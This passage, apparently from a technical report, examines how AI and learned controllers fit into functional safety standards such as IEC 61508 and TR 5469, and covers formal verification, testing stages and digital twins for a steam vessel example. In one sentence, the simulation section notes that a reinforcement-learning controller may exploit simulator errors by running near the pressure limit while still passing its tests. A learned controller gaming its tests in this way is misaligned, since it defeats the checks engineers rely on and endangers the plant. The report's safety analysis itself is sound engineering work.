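It is difficult to calculate the probability of a mistake that nobody has found, so IEC 61508 prescribes measures to prevent and detect mistakes, with more demanding measures at higher SILs. These include tracing each requirement through the design to a test, restricting the programming language to its safer features, and running every branch of the program. Engineers have some freedom to combine the measures.

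Many of these measures depend on a written specification, which a learned model may lack. TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted unchanged, explains that the choice of training data takes the specification's place. In an ordinary shutdown program, an engineer can point to the line that closes the valve when the pressure exceeds 8 bar. A neural network trained on thousands of pressure records may close the valve at the right time, but its response depends on many adjustable values, called parameters, and no single parameter represents the limit.

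Problems are also harder to fix one at a time in a learned controller. If an ordinary program responds badly to a failed sensor, engineers can add a rule and check mainly the parts it affects. Retraining a model on more examples of failed sensors may change its response to steam surges too.

An annex to TR 5469 goes through the software techniques in IEC 61508 one at a time and considers whether each suits AI. Many do, and the difficulties mostly concern techniques that examine a program from the inside:

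| Technique | Suitability for a learned model |
|---|---|
| Black-box, stress and probabilistic testing | Applicable |
| Tracing safety requirements to design and tests | Applicable, but the requirement may be hard to define |
| Coding standards and restricted programming languages | Applicable to the supporting software; very difficult for the model itself |
| Running every statement and branch | Possible for the code, but may cover too little of the range of inputs |
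| Formal proof | Possible for parts; hardly possible for a whole application |
| Design without stored state | Not appropriate |

Tests can run every branch of a simple neural network's code and still reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input. The network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so a single input can run nearly all of its code.

IEC 61508 mentions AI in an entry that TR 5469 lists as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which covers a technique for dealing with faults, not every use of AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes the entry more broadly, stating that the standard does not recommend the use of AI above SIL 1. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" and explain why.

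A model's accuracy is no substitute for these measures. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, note that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, which falls short of the rates that SILs require. Accuracy and SILs are not directly comparable, because accuracy counts every kind of mistake and a SIL limits only dangerous failures. A detector that missed one real demand in 100 would be on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. But a model that judged ten camera images a second with 99% accuracy would make 360 mistakes an hour. Even if only one mistake in a million were dangerous, the model would have 36 times as many dangerous failures per hour as SIL 1 allows.

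### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI by how a system uses it and by how well existing methods can assess it. The usage levels below follow the report, with examples for the steam vessel added.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to shut off the steam |
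| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make such decisions | A model checks the safety function's sensor for signs of wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A model generates part of the shutdown program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A model helps to develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the plant needs the safety function |
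| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A model on an isolated computer forecasts steam use for the accounts department |

A technology's class depends on the methods available to develop and review it. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

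One system can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, because engineers can review them like any other code, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand would normally be class I. A learned model might also be class I if engineers could extract its rules and verify them. A model's class can therefore change as methods improve, even if the model stays the same.

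At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 offers no adequate route for class III technology, and it allows learning only during development. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes, and a model may keep learning in use. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim level D, so assessors have good reason to check whether the model is really separated from the safety function.

The learned steam controller belongs at level C, since the report's example of that level is AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system. But a note adds that level C includes AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The controller arguably fails that condition with the old SIL 2 safety function, because its extra demands push the burst rate above the tolerable limit. Upgrading the function to SIL 3 would bring the rate back below the limit. The controller would still need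 an assessment as class I or II technology, and its parameters would have to stay fixed in use.

### Turning hazards into requirements for data

For AI that existing standards cannot fully cover, TR 5469 uses a "three-stage realisation principle", which divides the system's work into acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and human expertise, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers define the properties they want, identify the topics that affect those properties, choose methods to address those topics, and derive acceptance criteria.

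Developers of a model that detects dangerous pressure rises might require its data to be complete, including coverage of rare disturbances. They could check this by comparing the records with the hazard analysis. The acceptance criterion might be a minimum number of steam surges at every normal operating pressure. During training, they might require the model to perform well on unfamiliar records, which they could check by keeping the test data separate. For the outputs, they might require a decision within 0.1 seconds and a safe response whenever the model's confidence is low. They then need an overall argument that meeting the criteria makes the risk tolerable.

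The report also gives four questions for checking data against the hazard analysis:

- Do the data include every safety-related scenario that the team identified?
- Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?
- Are the data for each situation large and diverse enough?
- Do the model's results stay stable under the small variations that one would expect in practice?

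*Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, guidance from the British-based engineering institution IET, adds that data should have the same integrity as the safety function. If a contractor mislabels the pressure records, the errors can pass into a SIL 2 function even if nobody changes its program.

Unlike a single accuracy figure, this approach connects the training data to particular dangers. But gaps in the hazard analysis carry over into the data. If nobody realised that the liquid could generate its own heat, nobody would collect records of it doing so, yet the data could still pass all four checks. According to the report, even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

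### The standards now in draft

TR 5469 provides information, not requirements, so a developer cannot claim to comply with it. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will set requirements. The series covers AI within safety functions, ordinary safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the original proposal, argued that industries found AI hard to adopt because existing functional safety standards lacked comprehensive rules. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, states that developers should use part 1 together with existing functional safety standards.

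The work is slow. ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC, comments on a committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, still described the series as a committee draft in October, and wrote that no standard yet existed for putting AI into safety-critical systems. A developer might train and replace several generations of a model in that time.

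The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies part 1 to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the additional requirements in TS 22440, but does not extend that provision to class III. BSI's draft scope for part 3, on software, mentions class III, but the wording leaves its status unclear.

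The new edition will therefore recognise some learned software without providing the methods to assess it. According to IEC's summary of the changes, the new requirements on AI, human factors and security apply only to the hazard and risk analysis, with references to guidance elsewhere. If IEC publishes the edition before TS 22440 is ready, developers of class II systems will have a standard that depends on an unfinished document.

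### Whether to put AI inside a safety function

One argument against using machine learning in a safety function is that many safety functions are simple. For example, a logic unit might shut off the steam when at least two of three sensors read above 8 bar. Each reading is either above the limit or not, so an engineer can check all eight combinations in minutes. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission on workplace safety standards, points out that a deep-learning system is too complex for anyone to describe in full and is therefore difficult to evaluate fully. Ladkin's commentary on TR 5469, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), says that how to verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical applications is an open question. There is little reason to take on this difficulty where a simple rule can detect the hazard.

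Even a complete analysis of the logic shows only that it follows its specification. In the Iberian blackout, load shedding worked as the rules required and still drove the voltage higher. Some hazards are also hard to detect with simple sensors or fixed rules. A pressure sensor cannot detect a person lying on a railway track, and a fixed rule for recognising one in a camera image would probably miss many people. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that conventional safety controllers may not reliably handle unstructured data such as images. Without learned perception, a tired driver may have to spot these hazards, or they may not be detected at all.

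Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing what they need to detect. A light barrier around a robot stops the machine when anything interrupts the beam, so it does not have to recognise a person. This works for a robot in a corner of a factory but is hardly practical for hundreds of kilometres of open track. TR 5469 describes another partial answer, found in existing standards for detecting people. These specify measurable results regardless of the technology, such as a certain number of measurement points returning a value within a stated tolerance. Testers can check such a requirement definitively, but the result does not show whether the detector will recognise someone in a wheelchair, which is one of the report's examples of a case that is hard to specify.

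Letting a learned detector trigger the safe action but never block it is a sensible compromise. On the vessel, a detector that caught nine out of ten of the demands the ordinary safety function missed would reduce failures from 5 in 1,000 to 5 in 10,000, enough to offset the learned controller's extra demands. Before counting that reduction, the owner would need evidence of how the detector performs on those missed demands, which may be unusual enough for it to miss them too. Without that evidence, the detector could still add protection, but the calculation should leave it out. False alarms also limit this approach. An unnecessary shutdown at a chemical plant may only cost money, but unnecessary emergency braking on a train can injure standing passengers.

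The argument for learned perception is strongest where simpler methods cannot detect the hazard and stopping is safe. It is weak for a pressure limit, where the extra complexity would be hard to justify even if the model performed well in tests.

### Practice in railways and process plants

Railways currently use AI only for functions that are not safety-critical, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues. Their examples include neural networks that predict when track equipment will need maintenance. Safety-critical functions on the Copenhagen Metro include interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements and is SIL 4, and door control, which is SIL 3. The restriction applies mainly to models that engineers cannot fully understand. The paper cites a 1991 expert system for interlocking, but engineers can read the rules of such a system.

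A planned amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, largely continues this practice. According to iTeh's *Railway Applications*, the amendment would acknowledge AI's potential in non-safety-critical areas and give examples. The standard currently makes no recommendation for or against AI in software at "basic integrity", the level below SIL 1.

Process plants commonly keep protection separate from ordinary control. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2024) describes the usual arrangement as a sensor, a logic solver and a final element such as a shutdown valve, with a safety integrity level (SIL) set by the hazard and risk analysis. Flehmig and colleagues keep this separation in a proposed system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a confined space, one model estimates the leak rate and another forecasts where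 the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves if the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn.

The system has an input guard that checks for invalid sensor data and a monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs and unusual behaviour inside the models. An operator can also override the models' output. In tests, the average error in the predicted concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. However, the test data came from an open-ended rectangular channel, because the researchers knew of no open data set from the relevant space inside a ship.

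Flehmig and colleagues place the models at usage level D because the emergency shutdown works independently of them. That classification seems doubtful because the forecasts are useful for the shutdowns they could let operators prevent. Preventing shutdowns would reduce the demand rate on the shutdown system, and TR 5469 uses a change in that rate to illustrate level C. The choice of level matters in practice because, as the researchers note, level D would permit the models to keep learning during operation.

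In this design, the models and the emergency shutdown also use the same sensor readings. A sensor that reads low could both mislead the operators and delay the shutdown, so early action by the operators should not count as an independent layer of protection. The shutdown system needs a safety integrity level (SIL) high enough for all the leaks that would reach it without the forecasts.

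## Proving a controller's behaviour before it is used

A new learned controller has no plant records from which to estimate its failures, and tests cover only the situations that someone thinks to try. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that covers every situation within a stated range, and engineers can complete it before the controller moves a real valve. It needs four things:

- a model of the plant, usually equations that give its next state from its present state and the latest command
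- a model of the controller, including how often it acts
- a property to prove, such as "the pressure never reaches 8 bar"
- assumptions about everything else, such as the starting state, the size of disturbances and the accuracy of the sensors

A crude model of the steam vessel will do for illustration. Each second the vessel loses a tenth of its pressure, the steam valve adds *u* bar, and disturbances *w* add or remove up to 0.05 bar:

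*next pressure = 0.9 × pressure + u + w*

An ordinary controller might hold the vessel at 6 bar with the rule *u = 0.6 + 0.4 × (6 − pressure)*. At exactly 6 bar the vessel loses 0.6 bar a second and the valve replaces it. Putting the rule into the plant equation gives a model of the whole loop:

*next pressure = 0.5 × pressure + 3 + w*

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works out every pressure that could result from a whole range of starting pressures at once, whereas a simulation follows the vessel from only one.

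Suppose the vessel starts between 5.8 and 6.4 bar. After one second, the lowest possible pressure is 0.5 × 5.8 + 3 − 0.05 = 5.85 bar, and the highest is 0.5 × 6.4 + 3 + 0.05 = 6.25 bar. This range lies inside the starting range, so repeating the step can never take the pressure outside the starting range. In this model, the pressure therefore always stays below 8 bar.

Most plants have several state variables and nonlinear equations, so the set of reachable states soon becomes too complex to calculate exactly. Analysis tools therefore enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box, which contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the property holds. If it does contain some, the result is unknown, because the plant may never be able to reach them. The tool can then split the starting range into smaller pieces and try again, or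 search for a real violation by simulation.

The surplus can grow at every step. Suppose a tool calculates the range of the valve's effect separately from the range of the pressure, ignoring that one depends on the other, and then adds the two. For the first second it gets 5.61 to 6.49 bar, which is wider than the starting range because it combines the highest pressure with the extra steam that the controller would add only at the lowest. The error compounds, and by the sixth second the calculated range extends past 8 bar, even though nothing is wrong with the vessel or its controller.

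### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids calculating the future step by step. It is a function *B* that gives a number for each state *x* of the plant and meets three conditions:

1. *B(x) ≤ 0* for every state in which the plant may start.
2. *B(x) > 0* for every unsafe state.
3. Whenever *B(x) ≤ 0*, the next state also has *B ≤ 0*, whatever the permitted disturbance.

The plant therefore starts on one side of the barrier and cannot cross it, and all the unsafe states are on the other side. In a model that runs continuously instead of in steps, it is enough for the third condition that *B* never increases as the plant moves:

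*∇B(x) · f(x, w) ≤ 0*

Here *f* is the rate of change of the state with the controller in place, and *∇B* is the gradient of *B*.

For the vessel, *B = pressure − 7* works. It is at most −0.6 at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe region. From any pressure up to 7 bar, the next pressure is at most 0.5 × 7 + 3 + 0.05 = 6.55 bar, so the third condition holds too. The proof would still succeed with disturbances of 0.5 bar, ten times the assumed size. As an offline proof, the certificate needs no calculation once the plant is running, though some systems use barrier functions to correct commands during operation.

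Finding *B* is difficult. For a plant with few variables, engineers can search among simple formulas, or they can train a neural network to serve as the function. A trained function is only a candidate until a tool has checked the conditions over the whole range of states. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 12 such checks for control tasks with two to six state variables. The best tools proved six of the learned certificates and found counterexamples to the other six. The set deliberately included certificates from an early stage of training, so this failure rate is not typical of finished work.

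### Bounding a neural network

The vessel's ordinary controller is a single line of arithmetic, whereas a neural network consists of thousands or millions of small units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and replaces a negative total with zero, written *max(0, total)*.

Take a tiny network that receives two scaled readings, *a* and *b*, and sets how fast the steam valve opens, in per cent per second, as *2 × max(0, a − b)*. Suppose *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Then:

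- *a − b* lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5
- *max(0, a − b)* lies in the same range, because no value in it is negative
- the output lies between 0.2 and 1.0

These three lines prove that the output meets a requirement to stay below 1.2 for every combination of readings in the range. No number of tests could prove this, because there are infinitely many combinations. The output would not meet a requirement to stay below 0.9, and the readings *a = 0.6* and *b = 0.1* are a counterexample.

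This method, called interval arithmetic, works less well when the same quantity enters a calculation twice. The expression *max(0, x) − max(0, x)* is always zero, but when *x* is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives each term the range 0 to 1 and their difference the range −1 to 1. The same loss of dependence spoiled the calculation for the vessel, and it can make the bounds useless in a network with many layers.

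Better methods keep track of the dependence by bounding each neuron's output with straight lines in terms of the inputs. In the example, *max(0, x)* equals *x* throughout the range, so the tool subtracts *x* from *x* and gets zero. When *x* could be negative or positive, say between −1 and 1, no single line matches *max(0, x)*, but the neuron's output still lies between 0 and *(x + 1) ÷ 2*. If these bounds are too loose, the tool considers the negative and positive cases separately, and the lines are exact in each. Thirty such neurons would produce more than a billion combinations of cases, though a tool can often rule out large groups of them together. No known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

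### Results for networks on their own

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit. A tool solves an instance by proving the property or producing a valid counterexample.

α,β-CROWN won the main track of the 2026 competition, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances (about 94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives the best tool's result on some of the benchmarks.

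| Task of the networks | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Keeping a small drone stable | 275 | 80 | 80 |
| Predicting settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 68 |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36, all counterexamples |

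When researchers first checked these properties of the aircraft networks, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since the winning tool easily handled the largest network in the table. Some of that network's instances vary only a single pixel, whereas a safety certificate must hold across the plant's entire range of states.

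The grid networks come closest to the subject of this report. They predict a solution to the optimal power flow problem, which is to find how much each generator should produce to meet demand without breaking the grid's limits. The tools had to prove that the prediction would not violate these limits, including those on voltage and on the power in each line, by more than a set tolerance. The time limit for each proof averaged ten minutes. But each proof covers only small changes in demand around one known pattern, and the benchmark's designers concede that these changes do not exactly match physical laws. The networks also predict a steady state, so a proof of this kind would not have applied to a cascade like the Iberian blackout.

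Verifiers can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. A false proof is especially hard to detect because it is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers already knew the answer. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its results, so a property that narrowly holds under that assumption may fail in the controller. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

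### Results for controllers in a loop

A network's output can stay within limits while the plant it controls does not. An opening rate of 1 per cent per second is harmless at 5 bar but may not be at 7.9 bar. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister competition in which tools must analyse the controller and the plant together over a period of time. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table shows how long three of the tools took on some of the benchmarks, all on the same hardware.

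| Benchmark | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the one in front slows | 5 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Drone reaches and holds an altitude | 5 seconds | 33 seconds | 58 minutes | Not proved |
| Double pendulum stays within limits | 1 second | Not proved | 67 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 seconds | 6.9 minutes | 2.2 minutes | Not proved |
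| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 6 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 22 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 40 seconds | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

If it takes an hour of computing to prove how a controller will behave over five seconds of flight, that is acceptable when engineers do it once, before the drone takes off. It is far too slow for checking each command, and it becomes a burden if every retrained version of the controller needs a new proof.

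The controllers in these benchmarks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. Even so, frequent control steps make verification harder, because each step adds some overestimate to the calculated set of reachable states. In one benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart by acting every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten-second test. CORA proved that it works only after each side of the starting range was shrunk to 40% of its original length. For the docking spacecraft, CORA's simulations looked stable, but the calculated set grew explosively.

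Changing how a controller is trained may make it faster to verify. The researchers trained one of the two robot controllers in the ordinary way, on single points, and the other on whole sets of possible states. CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the first as the second. A company that intends to prove its controller safe would do well to consider verification time when choosing a training method.

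The benchmarks are all pendulums, vehicles and aircraft, and include no process plants, power grids or telecommunication networks. These tools may well be able to handle a single process vessel, which has few state variables and changes slowly, if someone can write down its chemistry. A national grid would be much harder because it has thousands of interacting machines. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale as a current challenge, along with the limited range of properties that the tools can express.

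AI agents are harder to verify. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that formal verification runs into severe problems of scale and specification when applied directly to large language models and similar systems. Even writing down the property to prove is hard, because an agent's input might be any sequence of maintenance notes and alarms, and nobody can list which replies would be safe. Zheng and colleagues recommend proving properties of the smaller components and interfaces around the model instead. On the vessel, engineers could leave the agent unverified and prove that the program receiving its requests never passes on a set point above 6.5 bar.

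### Checking a communication network before a change

Operators of communication networks can prove some properties of a planned configuration, meaning the settings that determine where each router and firewall sends messages and which messages it blocks. An engineer might want to prove that commands from the control centre can reach every substation after any single link fails, and that no office computer can reach a valve controller.

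The check works on sets of messages, much as reachability analysis works on sets of states. A tool reads the proposed configuration files and calculates the routes that the devices would choose. It then groups messages so that each device treats all the messages in a group the same way. The older and still common internet protocol has over four billion possible destination addresses, but a plant's network might treat them in only a few hundred different ways. For each group, the tool follows the message from device to device until it arrives, a firewall blocks it, or it enters a loop. It repeats the calculation for each failure of interest. A network with 40 links has 40 possible single failures and 780 possible pairs, which is manageable for a computer. If the property fails, the tool can show the engineer the exact message and path responsible.

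Because the devices follow fixed rules, such a check can be exhaustive, whereas a check on a learned controller could give only loose bounds. The exhaustive check's main gap is that it does not cover timing. The tool can establish that a path exists from the control centre to a substation, but the path may be so congested that a command arrives three seconds late. That delay would use more than half of the vessel's five-second time budget. The check also usually considers only the configurations before and after a change. Real devices update one by one, so a message sent during the change may meet a mixture of old and new rules.

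The check also does not cover faults in the devices' own software, or the content of a permitted message, such as a dangerous set point. In a mobile network, much of the behaviour depends on radio power, interference and the number of users, which the routing rules do not describe. An application that reduces a radio mast's power at night may therefore cut off a substation even though every proved property still holds.

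### Proofs written by AI

Formal proof has long been too laborious for most software. Autexier, a researcher at the German AI institute DFKI, notes that industry has used formal methods only where it must, as at the higher safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, or where a failure would be extremely expensive. The best-known example of the effort involved is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

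In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem published a project in which the language model Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes them as proofs of security properties in the compiled code, which is what the processor runs. Claude started from existing tests that feed a program many random inputs to see if it crashes. It turned each test into a formal statement that the program would not crash on any input, and proved it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs with inputs under 64 megabytes, and use a model of the processor and operating system. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that they run to about 180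 million lines. The Russian-language site OpenNET (2026) reports that the work also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

Nobody could read 180 million lines of proof, so a small program called a proof checker goes through every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models, because it does not matter if the model makes things up when the checker rejects the result and the model tries again. A checked proof gives stronger assurance than a result from Vibecheck, the tool that came second in VNN-COMP 2026, because the user has to trust Vibecheck's code when it reports that a property holds. Vibecheck's developers created it over two months, mostly with Claude, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track.

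The comparison with seL4 somewhat favours the new work, because the seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than not crashing. Even so, the cost of proof has fallen enough to change what a plant owner could reasonably ask for. A supplier now has weaker grounds for refusing to provide a proof of its shutdown program, or of the software that reads messages from the network.

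The checker does not test whether the statement is the one the engineers needed. *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, by Wang, Farrell and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, translated requirements written in ordinary language into properties that a verifier could check, for nine systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. This helps, but if the model turns "within two seconds of passing 8 bar" into "within two seconds of passing 9 bar", the verifier may well prove the wrong requirement without reporting an error. An engineer still has to read the specification, which is far shorter than the proof.

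Even a perfect proof about a controller's code establishes little about the plant. Suppose the vessel's shutdown program is proven to signal the valve to close within a tenth of a second of any reading above 8 bar. The valve may still stick, the sensor may read low, or the liquid may go on heating itself after the steam stops. For a learned controller, a proof that the code never crashes does not cover the controller's decisions, which depend on the network's weights. The proof can, however, rule out crashes as a cause of dangerous demands. If crashes accounted for a tenth of the vessel's 0.1 dangerous demands per year, eliminating them would reduce the rate to 0.09.

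### From the model to the plant

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out what has to be true for a proof to apply to real equipment. In simplified form:

*(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the property)*

A mathematical proof can show that a controller behaves as specified under stated assumptions, but checking whether those assumptions hold requires knowledge of the plant. If an assumption fails, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the plant.

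The barrier certificate for the steam vessel assumes that the controller receives the true pressure. If the sensor sticks at 5 bar, the controller's rule adds 0.6 + 0.4 × (6 − 5) = 1 bar every second, whatever the true pressure is. In the same plant model, starting from 6 bar, the pressure passes 8 bar after seven seconds and 9 bar, the steel's limit, after 14. The certificate still holds, however, if the sensor reads up to 1.1 bar too low. Engineers can calculate such a tolerance for each assumption, which is more informative than stating only that the controller is safe.

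Timing assumptions can also change the result of a verification. In one of the benchmarks from Sasaki and colleagues, a neural network controls a pendulum. Three tools modelled the controller as acting every 0.05 seconds and proved that it met the requirement. A fourth tool, which can only model a controller that acts continuously, found that the same neural network and pendulum did not meet it. On a shared communication network, where readings arrive late or not at all, the real control loop may match neither model.

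To find out which assumptions researchers state, Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and runtime assurance of computer-controlled physical systems. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by subject, sometimes with more than one label:

| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The model, such as its form or its accuracy | 53.8% |
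| Outside conditions, such as the environment, people or faults | 19.0% |
| The physical system, such as its starting state, actuators or timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, but the papers seldom stated how accurate or prompt the sensors had to be. They also rarely stated assumptions about their neural networks, mostly treating them as ordinary mathematical functions. One paper did better by assuming a limit on how many measurements would go missing in any run of a given length. A network engineer can test whether that limit holds, and an alarm can sound when it is exceeded.

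Many of the safety guarantees also applied only to particular starting states. The reachability proof for the vessel, for example, covers only starts between 5.8 and 6.4 bar, so it does not apply when operators restart the vessel cold at 1 bar. The barrier certificate does cover a cold restart, because *B* is below zero there as well. A buyer who heard only that the controller was "formally verified" would not know which of these proofs they were getting.

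Li and colleagues sorted the survey's statements by hand, and they acknowledge that the category for models may include some that belong elsewhere. Page limits may also have led researchers to leave out assumptions they had considered. The figures describe only published research, and an engineering firm's own files may be more or less thorough.

Some assumptions are never exactly true. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that engineers know quantities such as friction only approximately, that they leave minor effects out of their equations to keep them manageable, and that the real values shift as parts wear. Engineers usually deal with this by proving the property for a range of values wide enough to include the true one. A wider range takes more computing time and makes the proof more likely to fail, so it is tempting to narrow the range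 until the tool succeeds. The starting ranges that had to be shrunk for the competition tools are an innocent example. In a plant, someone other than the person running the tool should decide how wide the range has to be.

Where an uncertainty is random, Li and colleagues recommend stating the guarantee as a pair of probabilities:

*Pr[ Pr(the property holds in a run) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ*

The inner probability describes the controller's behaviour in operation, and the outer one accounts for chance variation in the data engineers used to estimate it. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, they would be 95% confident that at least 999 runs in 1,000 are safe. If a run lasts an hour and each unsafe run counts as one dangerous failure, the guarantee allows one failure every 1,000 hours, a hundred times the highest rate that SIL 1 permits.

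## Testing, simulation and what failure-free hours can show

A proof covers only a model of the plant, so engineers still have to test how the controller behaves with real valves, sensors and weather. They usually do this in stages, moving the controller closer to live equipment each time. If nothing goes wrong, they finish with a record of failure-free hours, which supports a much weaker claim about safety than its length suggests.

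### From a simulator to full use

To validate a learned controller for the steam vessel, engineers begin with a simulator, a program that calculates how the vessel would respond to each command. They can start the simulated vessel at any pressure, jam the valve, feed in a false reading and repeat the test thousands of times overnight. Many learned controllers are also trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The simulator used for training is a poor place to test the controller, because the controller may have learned to rely on the simulator's errors. If the simulator wrongly shows pressure dropping the moment the valve closes, the controller may learn to run near the limit and close the valve late, and still pass every test there. A second simulator built by a different team would catch some of these errors,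 but not the omission of a chemical reaction that neither team knew about.

The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing. Engineers load the controller onto the computer that will run it in the plant and connect that computer to a simulated vessel. The simulator sends the signals that a real sensor would send and reads the commands meant for the valve. This can reveal a decision that takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.1, a pressure in kilopascals sent to a program that expects bar, or a controller that freezes when a message goes missing. The hardware runs in real time, so simulating an hour of operation takes an hour. The valve is still simulated, so the test covers a stuck valve only if someone has programmed that fault.

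The controller can then run beside the live plant in "shadow mode", receiving real readings and calculating commands that nobody carries out. This shows how it reacts to noise, gaps in the data and unusual weather, and how often it disagrees with experienced staff. It cannot show whether a series of the controller's own commands would keep the pressure in the vessel steady, because the plant responds only to the operator. If the controller calculates that the steam valve should be 40% open while the operator has it at 50%, the pressure rises because of the operator's choice, and the controller's next command responds to a situation it would not have created.

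Under limited live control, the controller's actions change the readings it receives, so an oscillation may appear that shadow mode could not have produced. The owner might let the controller move the valve only between 40 and 60% open, on weekday mornings, with an engineer watching. These restrictions can also hide problems. If the controller commands 90% and the limit cuts it to 60%, no harm follows, but nobody will know about the command unless the system logs it.

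Full use exposes the controller to summer and winter, worn valves, new raw materials and the night shift. Events that happen once in several years may appear only at this stage, when a failure affects the plant at full scale.

### Digital twins

The simulator models the vessel as designed, while a digital twin models this particular vessel as it is now, because software keeps correcting the twin with measurements. Suppose the twin predicts 6.0 bar and the sensor reads 6.2. Neither figure is exactly right, so the software might set the twin's pressure halfway between them, at 6.1 bar.

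The software can also correct the equation. The crude model of the vessel assumes that it loses a tenth of its pressure every second. If the readings are higher than predicted hour after hour, the vessel may be losing less, perhaps because someone repaired the insulation, and the software can lower the figure. However, a sensor that has begun to read too high would produce the same pattern. The software would then fit the twin to the faulty sensor, and the two would match even though both were wrong.

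The twin also needs an up-to-date copy of the control program. Automation World's *Emerson Launches Curation Tool for Control Systems and Digital Twins* (2026) describes software that tracks changes to one control system and can deploy them to others. In telecommunications, Belter and Głąbowski list synchronisation among the challenges of using network twins in practice.

To test a command in advance, the software copies the twin's current state, applies the command and runs the equation forward. Suppose the controller proposes to add 1 bar of steam every second for six seconds, starting from 6.1 bar. The twin predicts that the pressure will reach 7.93 bar, just under the limit of 8 bar.

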